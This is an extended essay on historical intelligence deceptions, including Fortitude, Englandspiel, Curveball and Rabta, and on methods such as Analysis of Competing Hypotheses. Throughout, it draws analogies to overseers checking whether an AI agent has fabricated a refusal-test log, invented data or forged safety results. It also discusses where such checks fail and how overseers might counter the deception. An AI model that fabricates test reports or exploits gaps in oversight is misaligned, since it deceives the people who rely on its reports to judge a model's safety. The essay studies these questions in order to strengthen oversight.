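On 8 June the German high command ordered the 1st SS Panzer Division and troops of the Fifteenth Army to Normandy, where they might have broken the Allied foothold. The next day Garbo told his German contact that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack was yet to come. The high command reversed the order. MI5's *Agent GARBO* says his work contributed significantly to the success of D-Day, which is fair, though MI5 is praising its own agent. Hitler had told Ōshima much the same about the landings before Garbo's message arrived, and nobody can be certain what the high command would have done without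 the message.

Over the summer, events repeatedly contradicted the story. Patton appeared in Normandy when he was supposed to be in England preparing to attack Calais, so the Allies spread a rumour that he had lost his army group for refusing to hand over units to Montgomery. They named General Lesley McNair as his successor, but McNair visited Normandy and died there in an Allied air raid on 25 July, so they named a third commander. Formations that belonged to the imaginary attack also turned up in France. The double agents explained that the landings were going badly and that General Eisenhower, the supreme commander, had been forced to borrow them. The Allies did not end the operation until 28 September, well after the real invasion had succeeded.

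A careful German analyst could have found all of these contradictions between the evidence and the hypothesis, but finding them would not have settled much. Every explanation was believable, since armies do demote difficult generals and move divisions at short notice, and each one reached the Germans through channels that the British controlled. The usefulness of looking for inconsistencies therefore depends a good deal on who explains them. If an overseer asks why the refusal-test log has a two-minute gap, the agent will say that a server restarted, which is plausible.

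The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, a contributor to the CIA essays, predicted that people with a gift for empathy would detect deception better by asking whether the information as a whole formed a logical and credible plot than by using statistics. Fortitude is a difficult case for this proposal because Strangeways had rewritten the plan to make a credible plot, and real campaigns are often less tidy.

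### Jones's Lemma and the channels that nobody watched

*Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore* (1980), a CIA-sponsored study, tested the rules of thumb that deceivers use. According to its version of Jones's Lemma, named after the same R. V. Jones, deception becomes more difficult as the target gains channels of information. But up to a point, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, "the greater the likelihood of the deception being believed".

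Channels that a deceiver does not control make deception harder. A hoax is easier over the telephone than in person because the caller has only a voice to fake. Each added channel is one more thing to fake correctly, and one independent channel may be enough to expose the deception. Once the deceiver controls the channels, the target sees several sources agree and treats the agreement as confirmation. The same channels can therefore protect a target or mislead it, depending on who controls them, and the target may not know who does.

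Some of Whaley's figures are consistent with the second half. For each operation, he counted the kinds of ruse the attacker used, such as feints, planted rumours, false radio traffic and forged documents. He also counted how many of five aspects of the attack surprised the victim: the intention to fight at all, the time, the place, the strength and the style. At least four aspects surprised the victim in 9 of the 16 operations with five to eight kinds of ruse, but in only 9 of the 78 with one to four kinds. Whaley warned that he often knew of only some of the ruses. A large and famous success is also likely to leave more records, which would make it appear to have used more ruses.

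Fortitude supports the second half less than its reputation suggests. Roger Fleetwood-Hesketh, who had served on the deception staff, later found no evidence that false radio traffic or dummy equipment had contributed anything. The Germans were probably not listening to those frequencies. Wind and rain flipped many of the light dummy landing craft, but German aircraft could no longer fly over England to see them. Strangeways had foreseen this and refused to spend effort on dummy tanks. The army may have encouraged stories about such tanks after the war to draw attention away from the double agents, who had done most of the deceiving.

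Planners intended radio to be the main channel in the north because they thought German aircraft were unlikely to reach Scotland. Operators simulated an army based in Edinburgh, and British broadcasters read out football scores and wedding announcements for fictitious soldiers. The Germans seem not to have heard the radio traffic, but Hitler still had 13 divisions in Norway by late spring 1944.

Germany had no independent channel. It might have learned more from a few reconnaissance flights over the ports of south-east England, or from one spy who was really working for Germany, than from another hundred reports from Garbo's network. Overseers are usually better placed in this respect, because they can send twenty requests to the new model without asking the agent's permission, whereas the Germans could not have got a plane through the British defences at that stage of the war.

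False channels can also reveal what the deceiver is hiding. The Germans built decoy launch sites for the V-2, the long-range rocket they fired at London, and *Deception Maxims* reports that the decoys helped the British estimate the weapon's rate of fire. A convincing decoy has to fit the real operation in number and scale, so it carries some information about that operation even after the target recognises it as fake. Whaley noticed that intelligence analysts rarely took advantage of this. Once they had identified a dummy camp, they removed it from their maps, and he found no case in which they had mapped the dummies to see what the enemy wanted them to think. An overseer who catches an AI agent inventing one row of data could likewise correct the row and move on, or could ask why the agent needed that row.

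### Counting successful deceptions

For its numbers, *Deception Maxims* relied on an enlarged version of Whaley's collection, which covered 232 military engagements between 1914 and 1973.

| Engagements | Number | Followed by surprise |
|---|---|---|
| With deception | 131 | 123 (94 per cent) |
| – fitting what the target already believed | 110 | 106 (96 per cent) |
| – going against what the target believed | 21 | 17 (81 per cent) |
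| Without deception | 101 | about a third |

The 94 per cent measures how often targets were surprised, which is different from how often they believed the lie. Whaley counted a victim as surprised if it failed to predict the attack in even one respect, so a defender who rejected every false report about the place of the attack but misjudged its strength would still count. Surprise is also common in war without deception. Whaley found that roughly a third to a half of attacks miss their planned date, which confuses the defender even if the attacker didn't intend it.

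The comparison with undeceived targets depends on how Whaley chose his cases. For his 1969 collection, he chose 115 operations because they involved surprise, deception or both, and 53 because they involved neither. Of the 83 operations without deception that he tabulated, 30 (36 per cent) produced surprise. If he had chosen 200 operations with neither surprise nor deception instead of 53, the figure would have been 13 per cent. In an introduction to the 2007 reprint, he also wrote that, from about halfway through the research, he looked closely for even faint hints of deception whenever a source reported surprise, and then for confirmation from independent sources. This was a sensible way to find hidden deceptions, but it finds them mostly where surprise occurred, so a deception that fooled nobody was much less likely to enter the collection.

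The 94 per cent leaves out deceptions that did not end in a battle. Operation Cockade, in 1943, was a set of imaginary invasions meant to keep German forces in western Europe. *Deception Maxims* treats it as a failure, but no invasion followed, so it does not lower the 94 per cent. Whaley had counted it as a success. Nearly 50 German divisions were in France and the Low Countries that year, and he credited Cockade with holding perhaps 30 of them there. He gave similar credit to the threat against Norway, which he thought had tied down 16 to 18 divisions for 29 months. But Germany had its own reasons to garrison both places. Two careful studies can disagree about whether an operation worked at all, so a success rate calculated from many such judgments cannot be very exact.

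Whaley acknowledged that his tables could not prove that deception caused surprise, since commanders who like deception may also be better commanders. The collection does show that professional intelligence services, with every reason to be suspicious, have repeatedly accepted false pictures constructed for them. It gives no usable estimate of how often an attentive overseer would catch an AI.

The figures on preconceptions have a similar weakness, because someone had to decide afterwards what each target had believed. The difference between 96 and 81 per cent also rests on only eight failures, four in each group. Still, the difference is consistent with Bayes' rule, since evidence for something the target already thinks likely does not have to be strong. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had fortified the coast near Calais more heavily than anywhere else because he too considered it the natural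 place to land. In May 1944 his superior, Gerd von Rundstedt, estimated that the Allies could land at least 20 divisions in the first wave, though only eight arrived on D-Day. Against that estimate, the Normandy force looked small enough to be a diversion. Similarly, a laboratory that expects its new model to refuse dangerous requests will be easy to convince with a forged test result showing that it does. The 81 per cent is more worrying, because it suggests that a surprising result gives only slight protection.

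### Suspicion in the wrong place

Whaley found ten cases in which detailed documents about an attack reached the intended victim beforehand. Five were fakes that the attacker had planted, and the victims believed all five. One was a set of papers that the British put on a corpse and let drift ashore in Spain before the invasion of Sicily in 1943. The other five were genuine plans that the attacker had lost, including German plans for the 1940 attacks on Belgium and France. The victims dismissed four of the five genuine plans.

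Ten cases are very few, and the selection exaggerates the pattern. A victim who believes a genuine plan prepares for the attack, is less likely to be surprised, and so may never appear in a collection of surprises. But the four dismissals do show that suspicion can lead people to mistake genuine documents for planted ones. More suspicion would not have prevented these false alarms. The victims were already suspicious, but they could not tell a genuine document from a planted one by reading it, so they judged it by whether it agreed with what they expected.

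German intelligence made the opposite mistake with its own spies. *Deception Maxims* recounts that the British once deliberately tried to expose one of their double agents, and the Germans went on trusting him. Clumsily exposing one agent can be useful if it makes the others look genuine by comparison, but the Germans did not notice the clumsiness, though anyone looking for contradictions could have found them. The German officers who ran the agent probably did not want to report that their source was worthless, and a team that has built months of work on an AI agent's results may be just as reluctant to discredit them.

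Experience in deceiving others did not help either. While British officers were planning their own hoaxes, they continued to expect a German invasion for more than a year after Hitler had abandoned the plan, because he kept up a show of preparing for it. Whaley estimated that this kept about 25 British divisions at home for 18 months. He concluded that deceivers almost always succeed, however skilled their victims are at deception. He also had little faith in warnings to stay alert, since they do not tell analysts what to look for. He argued that analysts needed a procedure designed specifically to detect signs of deception.

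## How intelligence services missed, found and imagined deceptions

By 1942, Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which sent saboteurs and radio operators into occupied Europe, was teaching each operator to put two deliberate errors, called security checks, into every message. Only the operator and London knew what the errors should be. If a message arrived without them, London should have concluded that the operator was transmitting as a prisoner or that a German was impersonating him. In the Netherlands the checks gave the right warning from the start, but London ignored it.

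### Captured radios in the Netherlands

German counter-intelligence officers captured Huub Lauwers, one of SOE's first radio operators in the Netherlands, on 6 March 1942 and made him keep transmitting. He left out both security checks and worked the letters CAU and GHT into his messages. According to The Independent, he was confident that London would notice the missing checks. London responded by sending more agents, whom the Germans arrested as they landed, and soon they were running several captured radios. The operation, called Englandspiel (the England game), gave Germany nearly all the agents and weapons that SOE sent to the Netherlands over about two years. Most of the agents died. Braat (2018), in *Loyalty and Secret Intelligence*, counts 40 agents, and other counts go as high as 54.

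The Germans controlled almost everything that SOE heard from the country. Over the radios they reported resistance groups that did not exist and sabotage that never happened. If London asked for an agent to come home, they would reply that he had met with some disaster.

Leo Marks, SOE's head of codes, later said he had noticed that the Dutch messages contained no coding mistakes. Agents in other countries, coding in a hurry and afraid of arrest, did make mistakes, so Marks reasoned that German experts were coding the Dutch messages. Unanimous witnesses can be suspicious for the same reason. If one genuine message in five contained a coding error, thirty genuine messages in a row would be free of errors only about once in 800 times, whereas thirty from a careful cryptographer nearly always would be. The likelihood ratio would be about 800 in favour of German control.

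Two other signs were more direct. A British operator ended one transmission with HH, for "Heil Hitler", the usual German sign-off, and the operator at the other end immediately replied HH. Marks then sent a message so garbled that he thought German cryptographers could decode it but an ordinary agent could not. The reply showed that somebody had read it. This was a good test because a free agent would respond differently from Germans using a captured radio, and the Germans did not know they were being tested. An overseer could set a similar trap in the refusal test by including a corrupted request that no program can send. A real log would show an error on that line, but an AI inventing the log might carelessly record a refusal.

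Marks told a superior, who ordered him not to discuss the matter. In January 1943 he reported to SOE's leaders that the Germans probably held all or nearly all of its Dutch agents, but nobody acted for months. The leaders were probably unwilling to believe it, and they were also competing with MI6, the older intelligence service. Meanwhile the Royal Air Force had noticed that its flights to the Netherlands always arrived without opposition, at landing areas that seemed "too bloody perfect", but came under fire on the way home. It lost 12 aircraft this way in less than a year and stopped the flights after May 1943.

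Two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and John Ubbink, finally exposed the deception when they escaped. They reached Switzerland in the autumn of 1943 and told Dutch diplomats there what had happened. To discredit them, Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge, sent London a message, supposedly from another agent, saying that the two men had gone over to the Germans. London finally had a report from a source Giskes did not control, but judged it partly by his message. When the two men reached London, the British imprisoned them until after the Normandy landings.

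### The CIA's agents in Cuba

Press accounts of the CIA's failure in Cuba mention no warnings as obvious as the missing checks. In 1987 Florentino Aspillaga, a major who had worked in Cuban intelligence for about 25 years, defected to the United States. He told the CIA that nearly every spy it had recruited in Cuba since the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 was a double agent working for Fidel Castro.

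Cuba's government soon publicised the deception. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Duped CIA, ‘Double Agents’ Claim*, Cuban television showed hidden-camera film of American diplomats picking up bags in the woods outside Havana, and ten people told reporters how they had fooled the CIA. They included a tuna-boat captain, an airline cabin inspector, a bank official and an official of the Sugar Ministry. One said the CIA had awarded him a medal.

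Like Garbo's invented sub-agents, these people would have looked like independent witnesses with access to different parts of the Cuban state. But all ten said they had been working for Cuban intelligence before they met anyone from the CIA. In effect, the CIA picked its agents from candidates Cuba had chosen.

The CIA also seems to have thought the Cubans incapable of such an operation. Spyscape's *How Cuban Spies Became World Class Intelligence Traffickers* quotes Brian Latell, a retired CIA analyst, as saying that until 1987 Americans regarded them as "bush-league amateurs". Aspillaga said that the Cubans had deliberately encouraged this impression. In the worked example with a 5 per cent chance of a fabricator, an overseer who believed such a reputation would use a much smaller figure, and so would trust agreement too much.

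"Nearly every spy" may be an exaggeration. Defectors gain by having a lot to offer, and Time reported that Aspillaga also promised to name 350 Cuban agents inside foreign governments. Castro gained by humiliating the CIA. The Los Angeles Times noted that the doubles gave several reasons for going public, and they accused the CIA of spreading dengue fever without much evidence. Still, Aspillaga and the government he had betrayed had little reason to help each other, and both said Cuba had fooled the CIA on a large scale for many years.

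### One source that looked like several

Starting in 2000, an Iraqi asylum seeker codenamed Curveball told an allied intelligence service that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile factories. The service would not let Americans question him directly, but it passed its notes to the US Defense Department's human-intelligence service, which distributed about 100 reports. In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies stated in a joint estimate that Iraq had such factories, and they attributed the claim to multiple sources.

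Curveball controlled only what he said, but the agencies' handling of his reports made him look like several sources. Three other people had supplied one report each about mobile facilities. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service had judged one of them a fabricator, and in May 2002 the Defense Department's intelligence service issued a warning about him. But the service neither recalled his report nor attached the warning to it, and by July analysts were using the report again. Another of the three withdrew his story in 2003, and the third also proved doubtful. That left Curveball's hundred reports, which all came from one source.

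Few senior people knew how narrow the evidence was. Over lunch in the autumn of 2002, a CIA division chief heard that the allied service's own representative suspected Curveball of being a fabricator. He passed this on but thought it unimportant because he assumed there was plenty of other reporting. Analysts also often answered senior officials' questions about the President's daily intelligence briefing with another briefing item. Other readers might then take the number of items as a sign of how important or well supported the subject was.

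Nobody had properly checked Curveball himself. The Defense Department's service saw its job as passing on his reports and left the checking to analysts. But analysts working from reports can establish only that a story is internally consistent, technically plausible and the kind of thing its source could know. Curveball's story did well on all three. American contractors reproduced the design he had described and found that it worked. This proved that such a factory could exist, but a technically competent liar would also have described a workable design.

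Satellite images clearly contradicted Curveball's account on at least one point. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that the images showed a wall across the path he said the mobile factories used. CIA analysts knew about the wall but discounted it, suggesting that Iraq might have put up a temporary structure to fool satellites. The CIA treated failed searches the same way, and wrote in a memorandum to a senior policymaker that years of fruitless inspections "indicate they are well hidden". Each failed search should have made the analysts less confident that the factories existed, unless Iraq could hide them perfectly, in which case the searches were no evidence either way.

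The analysts were so ready to suspect Iraq of deception that they distrusted the satellite image, which Curveball could not alter, and believed him instead.

In December 2002 a CIA operations officer argued at a heated meeting that the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the places he described. She also thought he could have found some of his information in published sources. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst prevailed, and Secretary of State Colin Powell used the claims at the United Nations on 5 February 2003 without hearing about the doubts.

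After the invasion, investigators could check Curveball's claims in Iraq itself. In May 2003 the CIA presented two captured trailers as probable mobile factories. Curveball was shown photographs of them and said he recognised some of the components, so a suspect source was helping to confirm his own story. Closer inspection showed that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen. Curveball's former supervisors said that his office had fired him in 1995, the year he claimed its secret programme had begun. He also said he had seen an accident that killed 12 people in 1998, but travel records showed that he was abroad at the time. When the CIA finally questioned him in person in March 2004, he could not explain the wall, which had been visible in the images for at least three years.

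### A staged fire and disguised bunkers

American analysts have also detected deceptions without going to the site or hearing from a defector, and *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline* (Bruce, 2020) describes two cases. Bruce's account of these successes may be somewhat generous, because he spent half of his 24-year career working against foreign deception, wants the agencies to revive that work, and wrote without access to classified records.

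In March 1990 Libya faked a fire at its chemical weapons plant at Rabta to convince the world that the plant was out of action. Staff painted burn marks on the walls, burned tyres to make smoke and sent in ambulances. Libya could arrange anything at the plant that a satellite might photograph, and American intelligence reports initially accepted the fire as real. An analyst who had recently taken the CIA's new course on deception then re-examined the case, using Analysis of Competing Hypotheses and several kinds of intelligence, and concluded that the plant was undamaged and still in production.

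Bruce credits the technique, although the course may have helped just by prompting the analyst to ask whether somebody had staged the fire. Even for this small deception, Libya needed paint, tyres, vehicles and drivers, and had to make them look like a real fire from above. An AI agent inventing a test log has no such physical objects to arrange.

The Soviet Union kept up its deception for much longer. From the late 1940s it built deep underground command posts near Chekov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, to protect its leaders in a nuclear war. From above, the sites looked like research and development facilities. In the early 1980s a US Air Force group compared images taken over ten years, looking for anomalies and changes, and worked out their purpose.

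Any one of those images might have fitted the cover story. To defeat the comparison, Soviet planners would have had to maintain the disguise every time a satellite passed, without knowing which details analysts would later compare. They also could not alter photographs already in an American archive. An overseer gains something similar by copying an AI agent's log, as the agent writes it, to storage the agent cannot alter. The agent still controls what it writes, but it has to write it before it knows what the overseer will ask. However, the method is slow. The Soviets had kept the bunkers' secret for about three decades.

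### What exposed each deception

| Deception | Contradiction visible beforehand | Who noticed it | What exposed the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captured radios, Netherlands | Missing security checks, messages free of errors | SOE's head of codes | Two agents who escaped |
| CIA agents in Cuba | None mentioned in press accounts | Apparently nobody | A defector |
| Curveball | A wall across the factories' route | Two foreign services and CIA analysts | Physical inspection, interviews and travel records |
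| Fire at Rabta | Signs that the damage was fake | A newly trained analyst | Contradictions between the fire story and several kinds of intelligence |
| Soviet bunkers | Anomalies over years of images | US Air Force analysts | A ten-year record of images |

Contradictions alone exposed only one of the five deceptions, the fire at Rabta, and codebreaking exposed none. In the Netherlands and Iraq, people saw serious contradictions long before the truth came out, but their colleagues ignored the contradictions or explained them away until somebody brought outside evidence.

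Every deception in the table eventually failed, since an undiscovered one could not be listed. Cuba's might still be unknown if Aspillaga had not defected. A deception with no visible flaws and no defectors would leave historians nothing to find, so the table probably exaggerates how often deceivers make noticeable mistakes. But it also leaves out fabricators whom services catch quickly and quietly. The source whom the CIA judged a fabricator in 2002, only about three months after he first spoke to American interviewers, is known mainly because somebody later used his report by mistake. These cases therefore cannot show what share of deceptions succeeds.

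Hindsight also makes some clues look better than they were. A Defense Department officer who met Curveball in 2000 noticed that he had a terrible hangover, and that he spoke excellent English although the allied service had said he spoke none. Neither detail was strong evidence of fabrication, because plenty of truthful informants drink, and the service may have lied about his English to keep him to itself. Even a missing security check is weak evidence of capture if agents who are still free often forget theirs. Marks's garbled message gave a much better clue because he had worked out in advance how a genuine agent would respond.

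### Genuine evidence that looked false

On 10 January 1940 a German pilot got lost in fog and crash-landed in neutral Belgium, near a village called Malines in French. His passenger, Major Helmuth Reinberger, was carrying orders for an attack on Belgium and the Netherlands. Reinberger tried twice to burn them, but the Belgians saved enough to make out the general plan. The usual summary, that the intended victims dismissed the papers as a plant, is only partly true.

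The Belgians doubted the papers for about a day. Then General Raoul Van Overstraeten, the king's military adviser, decided they were basically genuine because they matched an earlier warning from Italy's foreign minister of an attack around 15 January. The Belgians also tested Reinberger, who had carried the papers. Interrogators pretended they could not make sense of the burnt fragments, then secretly recorded his meeting with German military attachés. He told them he had made the papers unreadable. An officer knowingly delivering forged plans would have had no reason to tell his own side this. The test could not rule out a forger who had used Reinberger without his knowledge, but it was more informative than rereading the papers.

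The Dutch commander, Izaak Reijnders, rejected the warning that the Belgians sent him, telling their attaché, "I don't believe in them at all." He was wrong, but his scepticism was not unreasonable, because the Belgians had hidden where their information came from and he had very little else to judge it by.

Then the prediction appeared to fail. On 13 January an informant in Berlin warned that Germany would attack the next day, and Belgium's chief of staff recalled 80,000 soldiers from leave. No attack came, and the chief of staff, who had acted without the king's permission, resigned at the end of the month. Hitler had in fact ordered an attack for 17 January, but he postponed it and the Germans did not invade until May, so to anyone outside Berlin the genuine plan looked much like a fake.

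The Germans were also wrong about the same papers. After the attachés reported what Reinberger had said, General Alfred Jodl, the head of operations at the German high command, wrote in his diary that the case was "burnt for certain". Everyone who had passed him this news believed it. The Belgians had misled the Germans by controlling what one honest witness believed. Like the Allied airmen who bombed radar stations near Calais, they did this without inserting false messages into any German channel.

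The best-known American false alarm concerned Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer who defected in 1964. James Angleton, who ran counter-intelligence at the CIA from 1954 to 1974, and some of his colleagues suspected that Moscow had sent Nosenko to mislead them. Nosenko had given them some reason for doubt, for instance by exaggerating his rank. The CIA imprisoned him for more than three years before accepting that he was a genuine defector. According to Bruce, the suspicions lasted a decade and were part of a theory of a Soviet "master plot" that greatly exaggerated the extent of Soviet deception.

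The theory that Moscow controls everything is hard to disprove from the evidence it covers. Its believers can take contradictions in a defector's story as proof that he is lying, and a consistent story as proof that Moscow prepared him well. Either kind of story is about as likely if the theory is false as if it is true, so neither should change anyone's mind about it. An overseer who assumed that an AI agent controlled every channel would have the same problem, and could solve it only by finding a channel that the agent demonstrably could not reach.

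If Aspillaga was right, the CIA trusted dozens of false agents in Cuba in the same years that it suspected Nosenko, a genuine defector from Moscow. Being more suspicious in general might have helped the agency with the Cubans, but it would have made its treatment of Nosenko even worse.

Excessive suspicion did harm in the Netherlands too. After Englandspiel, the British distrusted the whole Dutch resistance. When they tried to seize bridges across the Dutch rivers in September 1944, they ordered the airborne division leading the attack not to cooperate with the resistance. The resistance could have given the division intelligence and a way to communicate, which the division badly needed before it had to withdraw with heavy losses.

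### Why agencies stop looking for deception

Angleton's excesses also discredited later work on deception. Bruce reports that in the early 1980s many senior CIA operations officers thought strategic deception was an imaginary threat that had already damaged their operations once. William Casey, who became director in 1981, disagreed, and had strong support from the White House and Congress. Under him the CIA set up a group of fewer than ten analysts to study foreign deception. In 1984 the group convened about 75 officials to debate whether the Soviet Union had ever carried out a strategic deception against the United States, or could. An after-action report divided them into believers, non-believers and agnostics, and hardly anyone changed their mind.

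The group did not last long after Casey died in 1987. Managers moved its analysts to other work, and the CIA later dropped its deception course, citing a lack of interest. James Woolsey, who became director in 1993, compared this to a navy not teaching its sailors to swim, and rebuilt the effort on a larger scale. Between 2002 and 2015 a graduate programme trained more than 750 people. But most of the other work began to decline in the early 2000s, and Bruce describes it as close to comatose within a year or two of the 2002 failure over Iraq.

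Bruce gives three reasons for the decline:

- Work on deception cuts across collection, analysis and counter-intelligence, so managers have never known where to put it.
- Once most analysts had learned something about deception, agencies decided that every analyst could do the job, and lost their specialists.
- Budgets follow immediate threats, and agencies rarely discover a major deception.

The last reason is the most troubling, because an agency that stops looking will find fewer deceptions and can then cite the small number as a reason not to look. Another difficulty, Bruce notes, is that every discovery shows that colleagues had believed something false. The Rabta finding was controversial inside the intelligence agencies for this reason, although it was correct. An AI laboratory's auditors could easily meet the same reaction if they found that the company had relied on a fabricated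 test when it released a model.

To show that the subject matters, Bruce cites his own study of eight major intelligence failures, including Pearl Harbor, the 1973 Yom Kippur War and Iraq's weapons. He found that deception had contributed to six of them, and successful concealment to all eight. Without a similar count for intelligence successes, these figures cannot show how much deception raises the risk of failure. His argument for keeping specialists is more persuasive when he relies on the Rabta case, in which one trained analyst corrected a mistake that others had already published.

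### Fabricators who use AI

Curveball had to invent his own story and remember it. Mulligan (2026), in *Espionage in Our AI Future*, an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that later fabricators will have much more help. An informant could give a language model his colleagues' names, his office's structure, his past reports and notes on the questions his CIA contact usually asks, then ask it for plausible secrets to sell. He could run the model on his own computer to avoid surveillance. Someone with a suitable job title but no secrets could do the same.

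Until recently, a fabricator usually needed an intelligence service's help to produce convincing photographs, videos or documents. Mulligan points out that anyone can now make them with widely available software. He documents no cases and says only that agents may already be doing this, but his argument is believable because an ordinary user could carry out each step.

This help might have prevented some of Curveball's mistakes. Mulligan notes that high-quality satellite imagery is now free on the internet. A fabricator with an AI assistant could check his description of a site against it and move the imaginary factories' route away from the wall. He could also ask the assistant to search 100 reports for contradictions before anyone at the CIA did. But the assistant could not easily change the travel records that placed Curveball abroad, or what his former supervisors remembered. The checks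 that exposed him would mostly still work, but the warning that analysts missed in 2001 might never have appeared.

Mulligan's main remedy is to rely more on human sources. He imagines a country that produces ten fake telephone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An eavesdropper could record them all without knowing which to believe, but an agent inside the government might know which calls had taken place without knowing what anyone had said. Similarly, an engineer who watched the refusal test could confirm that it ran without being able to judge the answers. Human sources, such as Curveball, also need checking, so Mulligan suggests using drones to see whether agents really work where they claim to.

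## Experiments on structured methods for weighing evidence

The analyst who saw through Libya's staged fire at Rabta used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), one of the best-known written procedures for weighing evidence in intelligence work. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed it partly because he thought analysts were easy to deceive. After the failures over the September 2001 attacks and Iraq's weapons, a 2004 law made structured techniques compulsory in American intelligence work, and agencies in several countries now teach ACH. An overseer of AI could use it, since it needs little more than a table. But ACH works by counting the contradictions between the evidence and each hypothesis, so someone who writes most of the evidence can choose which contradictions appear.

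### How ACH works

An analyst using ACH begins by listing hypotheses that might explain a situation, ideally so that exactly one must be true. The analyst lists the evidence and draws a matrix with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each item. Taking one row at a time, the analyst marks the item as consistent or inconsistent with each hypothesis, usually on a scale from +2 to −2. The analyst removes any item that fits every hypothesis equally well, because it cannot help to choose between them. The analyst then adds up the negative marks and prefers the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on one or two items, reports the conclusion, and lists future events that would change it.

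ACH leaves the positive marks out of the total. In an example from *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), it therefore ranks a hypothesis with four marks of +2 and one of −2 below a hypothesis with just one +1 and one −1. The rule resembles the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that evidence can refute a theory but never prove it. Mandel and colleagues object that Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan refutes, and that few questions in intelligence work involve claims of that kind.

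Ignoring supporting evidence does partly protect analysts, because planted evidence that merely fits a false story doesn't strengthen the case for it. Only evidence against the true explanation helps a deceiver, but the planners of Operation Fortitude had produced plenty of that.

### A matrix for Normandy

Suppose a German analyst had drawn up an ACH matrix in July 1944, about a month after the landings, to decide where the main Allied attack would come. The scores are illustrative, with −2 for a strong contradiction, −1 for a weaker one, and 0 for anything else.

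| Evidence | Main attack at Calais, honest sources | Main attack in Normandy, honest sources | Main attack in Normandy, controlled sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents report an army group waiting in south-east England (planted) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Garbo reports that the landings are a diversion (planted) | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Allied aircraft bomb more targets outside Normandy than inside it (staged) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
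| Allied divisions land in Normandy (genuine) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A division supposedly bound for Calais turns up in Normandy (genuine) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | −1 | −5 | 0 |

If the analyst considers only the two hypotheses that assume honest sources, Calais scores better under ACH, at −1 against −5 for Normandy. The analyst has followed the procedure correctly, and each mark is reasonable. But all the evidence against Normandy came from the Allies, who wanted the Germans to reject that hypothesis. The landing itself fits both hypotheses, so the analyst would remove it from the matrix.

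Some versions of ACH give less weight to sources that seem unreliable. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used a scoring rule modelled on the usual ACH software, in which a highly relevant item counts half as much if its credibility is low instead of high. Halving the scores of the planted and staged items would raise Normandy's total to −2.5, which is still worse than −1. The Germans also had little reason to halve the agents' scores, since most of what the agents had told them was true.

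### A hypothesis that nothing contradicts

An analyst who suspects deception can add it as a hypothesis, as in the last column of the table. This hypothesis scores 0 and correctly ranks first. But it would also have scored 0 if Patton's army had been real and the agents honest, because their reports would have been just as consistent with an Allied plot. If the agents had named Normandy as the main target, the analyst could have concluded that the Allies were trying to draw German forces away from Calais. ACH eliminates a hypothesis by finding evidence against it, but a suspect source's reports cannot be evidence against the hypothesis that the source is controlled unless that hypothesis also specifies what the source will report.

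Years before he published Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), Heuer (1981) wrote in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception* that once an analyst assumes deception, the hypothesis is "almost immune to disconfirmation". He thought this was why the CIA mishandled the case of Yuri Nosenko, a genuine defector whom it imprisoned.

Bayes' rule cannot eliminate the control hypothesis either, but it does not automatically rank that hypothesis first. Suppose the analyst starts with a probability of 60 per cent for Calais with honest sources, 35 per cent for Normandy with honest sources, and 5 per cent for Normandy with controlled sources. The planted items are about equally probable if the sources are honest and the target is Calais, or if the Allies control the sources. They are very improbable if the sources are honest and the target is Normandy. After seeing them, the analyst should put Calais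 at about 92 per cent and control at about 8 per cent, which leaves the odds between the two at 12 to 1. ACH does not use starting odds, so it ranks control first however unlikely control was beforehand.

In the refusal test, the corresponding hypothesis is that the agent invented all four files. ACH would rank it first or equal first whether or not the agent was honest. An overseer who followed that ranking could never accept an honest report with confidence, but one who left the hypothesis out would accept every consistent fabrication.

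The control hypothesis becomes useful when it predicts what a source that the deceiver cannot influence would show. If the Allies control the agents and the camps in south-east England are nearly empty, a German reconnaissance aircraft should photograph nearly empty camps. A photograph of 20 full camps would count heavily against the hypothesis. An analyst can use the matrix as a reminder to look for such photographs, but still needs the photographs themselves.

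### Why more suspicion may not help

Heuer's 1981 argument was mainly about psychology and drew on laboratory experiments. He had repeated several of them informally with analysts, but warned that the laboratory results might not carry over to intelligence work. One finding was that people are more confident in a small body of consistent evidence than in a larger body with some contradictions. This favours a deceiver who can keep contradictory information from the target.

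He also argued that people tend to accept or reject a source completely. An analyst who accepts a report that is 80 per cent likely to be accurate will then reason as if it were certain. If a conclusion depends on three such reports, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are accurate is 51 per cent.

Missing evidence is particularly easy to overlook. Heuer cites an experiment in which researchers showed people, including experts, a diagram of everything that might go wrong with a system. One group saw a version with parts left out and did not notice gaps that should have been obvious. Heuer therefore advised analysts to ask what they would expect to see if an enemy were planning a particular action, how likely they would be to see it, and what to infer if they did not. An overseer can ask the same questions about the evidence that should exist if a test really sent 400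 requests to a model.

Exposing a fabrication may not undo its effects either. In another experiment, people tried to tell real suicide notes from invented ones, and the researchers told them they were doing well or badly regardless of their answers. Even after the researchers explained this, people went on believing the feedback about their ability. Heuer thought people could likewise go on believing information from a double agent after the agent was exposed. An overseer who learns that an AI invented its safety test might still feel that the new model is probably safe.

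Heuer doubted that making analysts more suspicious would help. A magician uses the audience's alertness to direct its attention. An analyst who distrusts all the evidence has to fall back on preconceptions, and will tend to dismiss evidence that does not fit them. If the deceiver is reinforcing those preconceptions, the analyst will throw out the genuine evidence. Suspicion also produces false alarms, as in November 1977, when Israeli military intelligence judged that President Anwar Sadat's offer to visit Jerusalem was probably a cover for an Egyptian attack.

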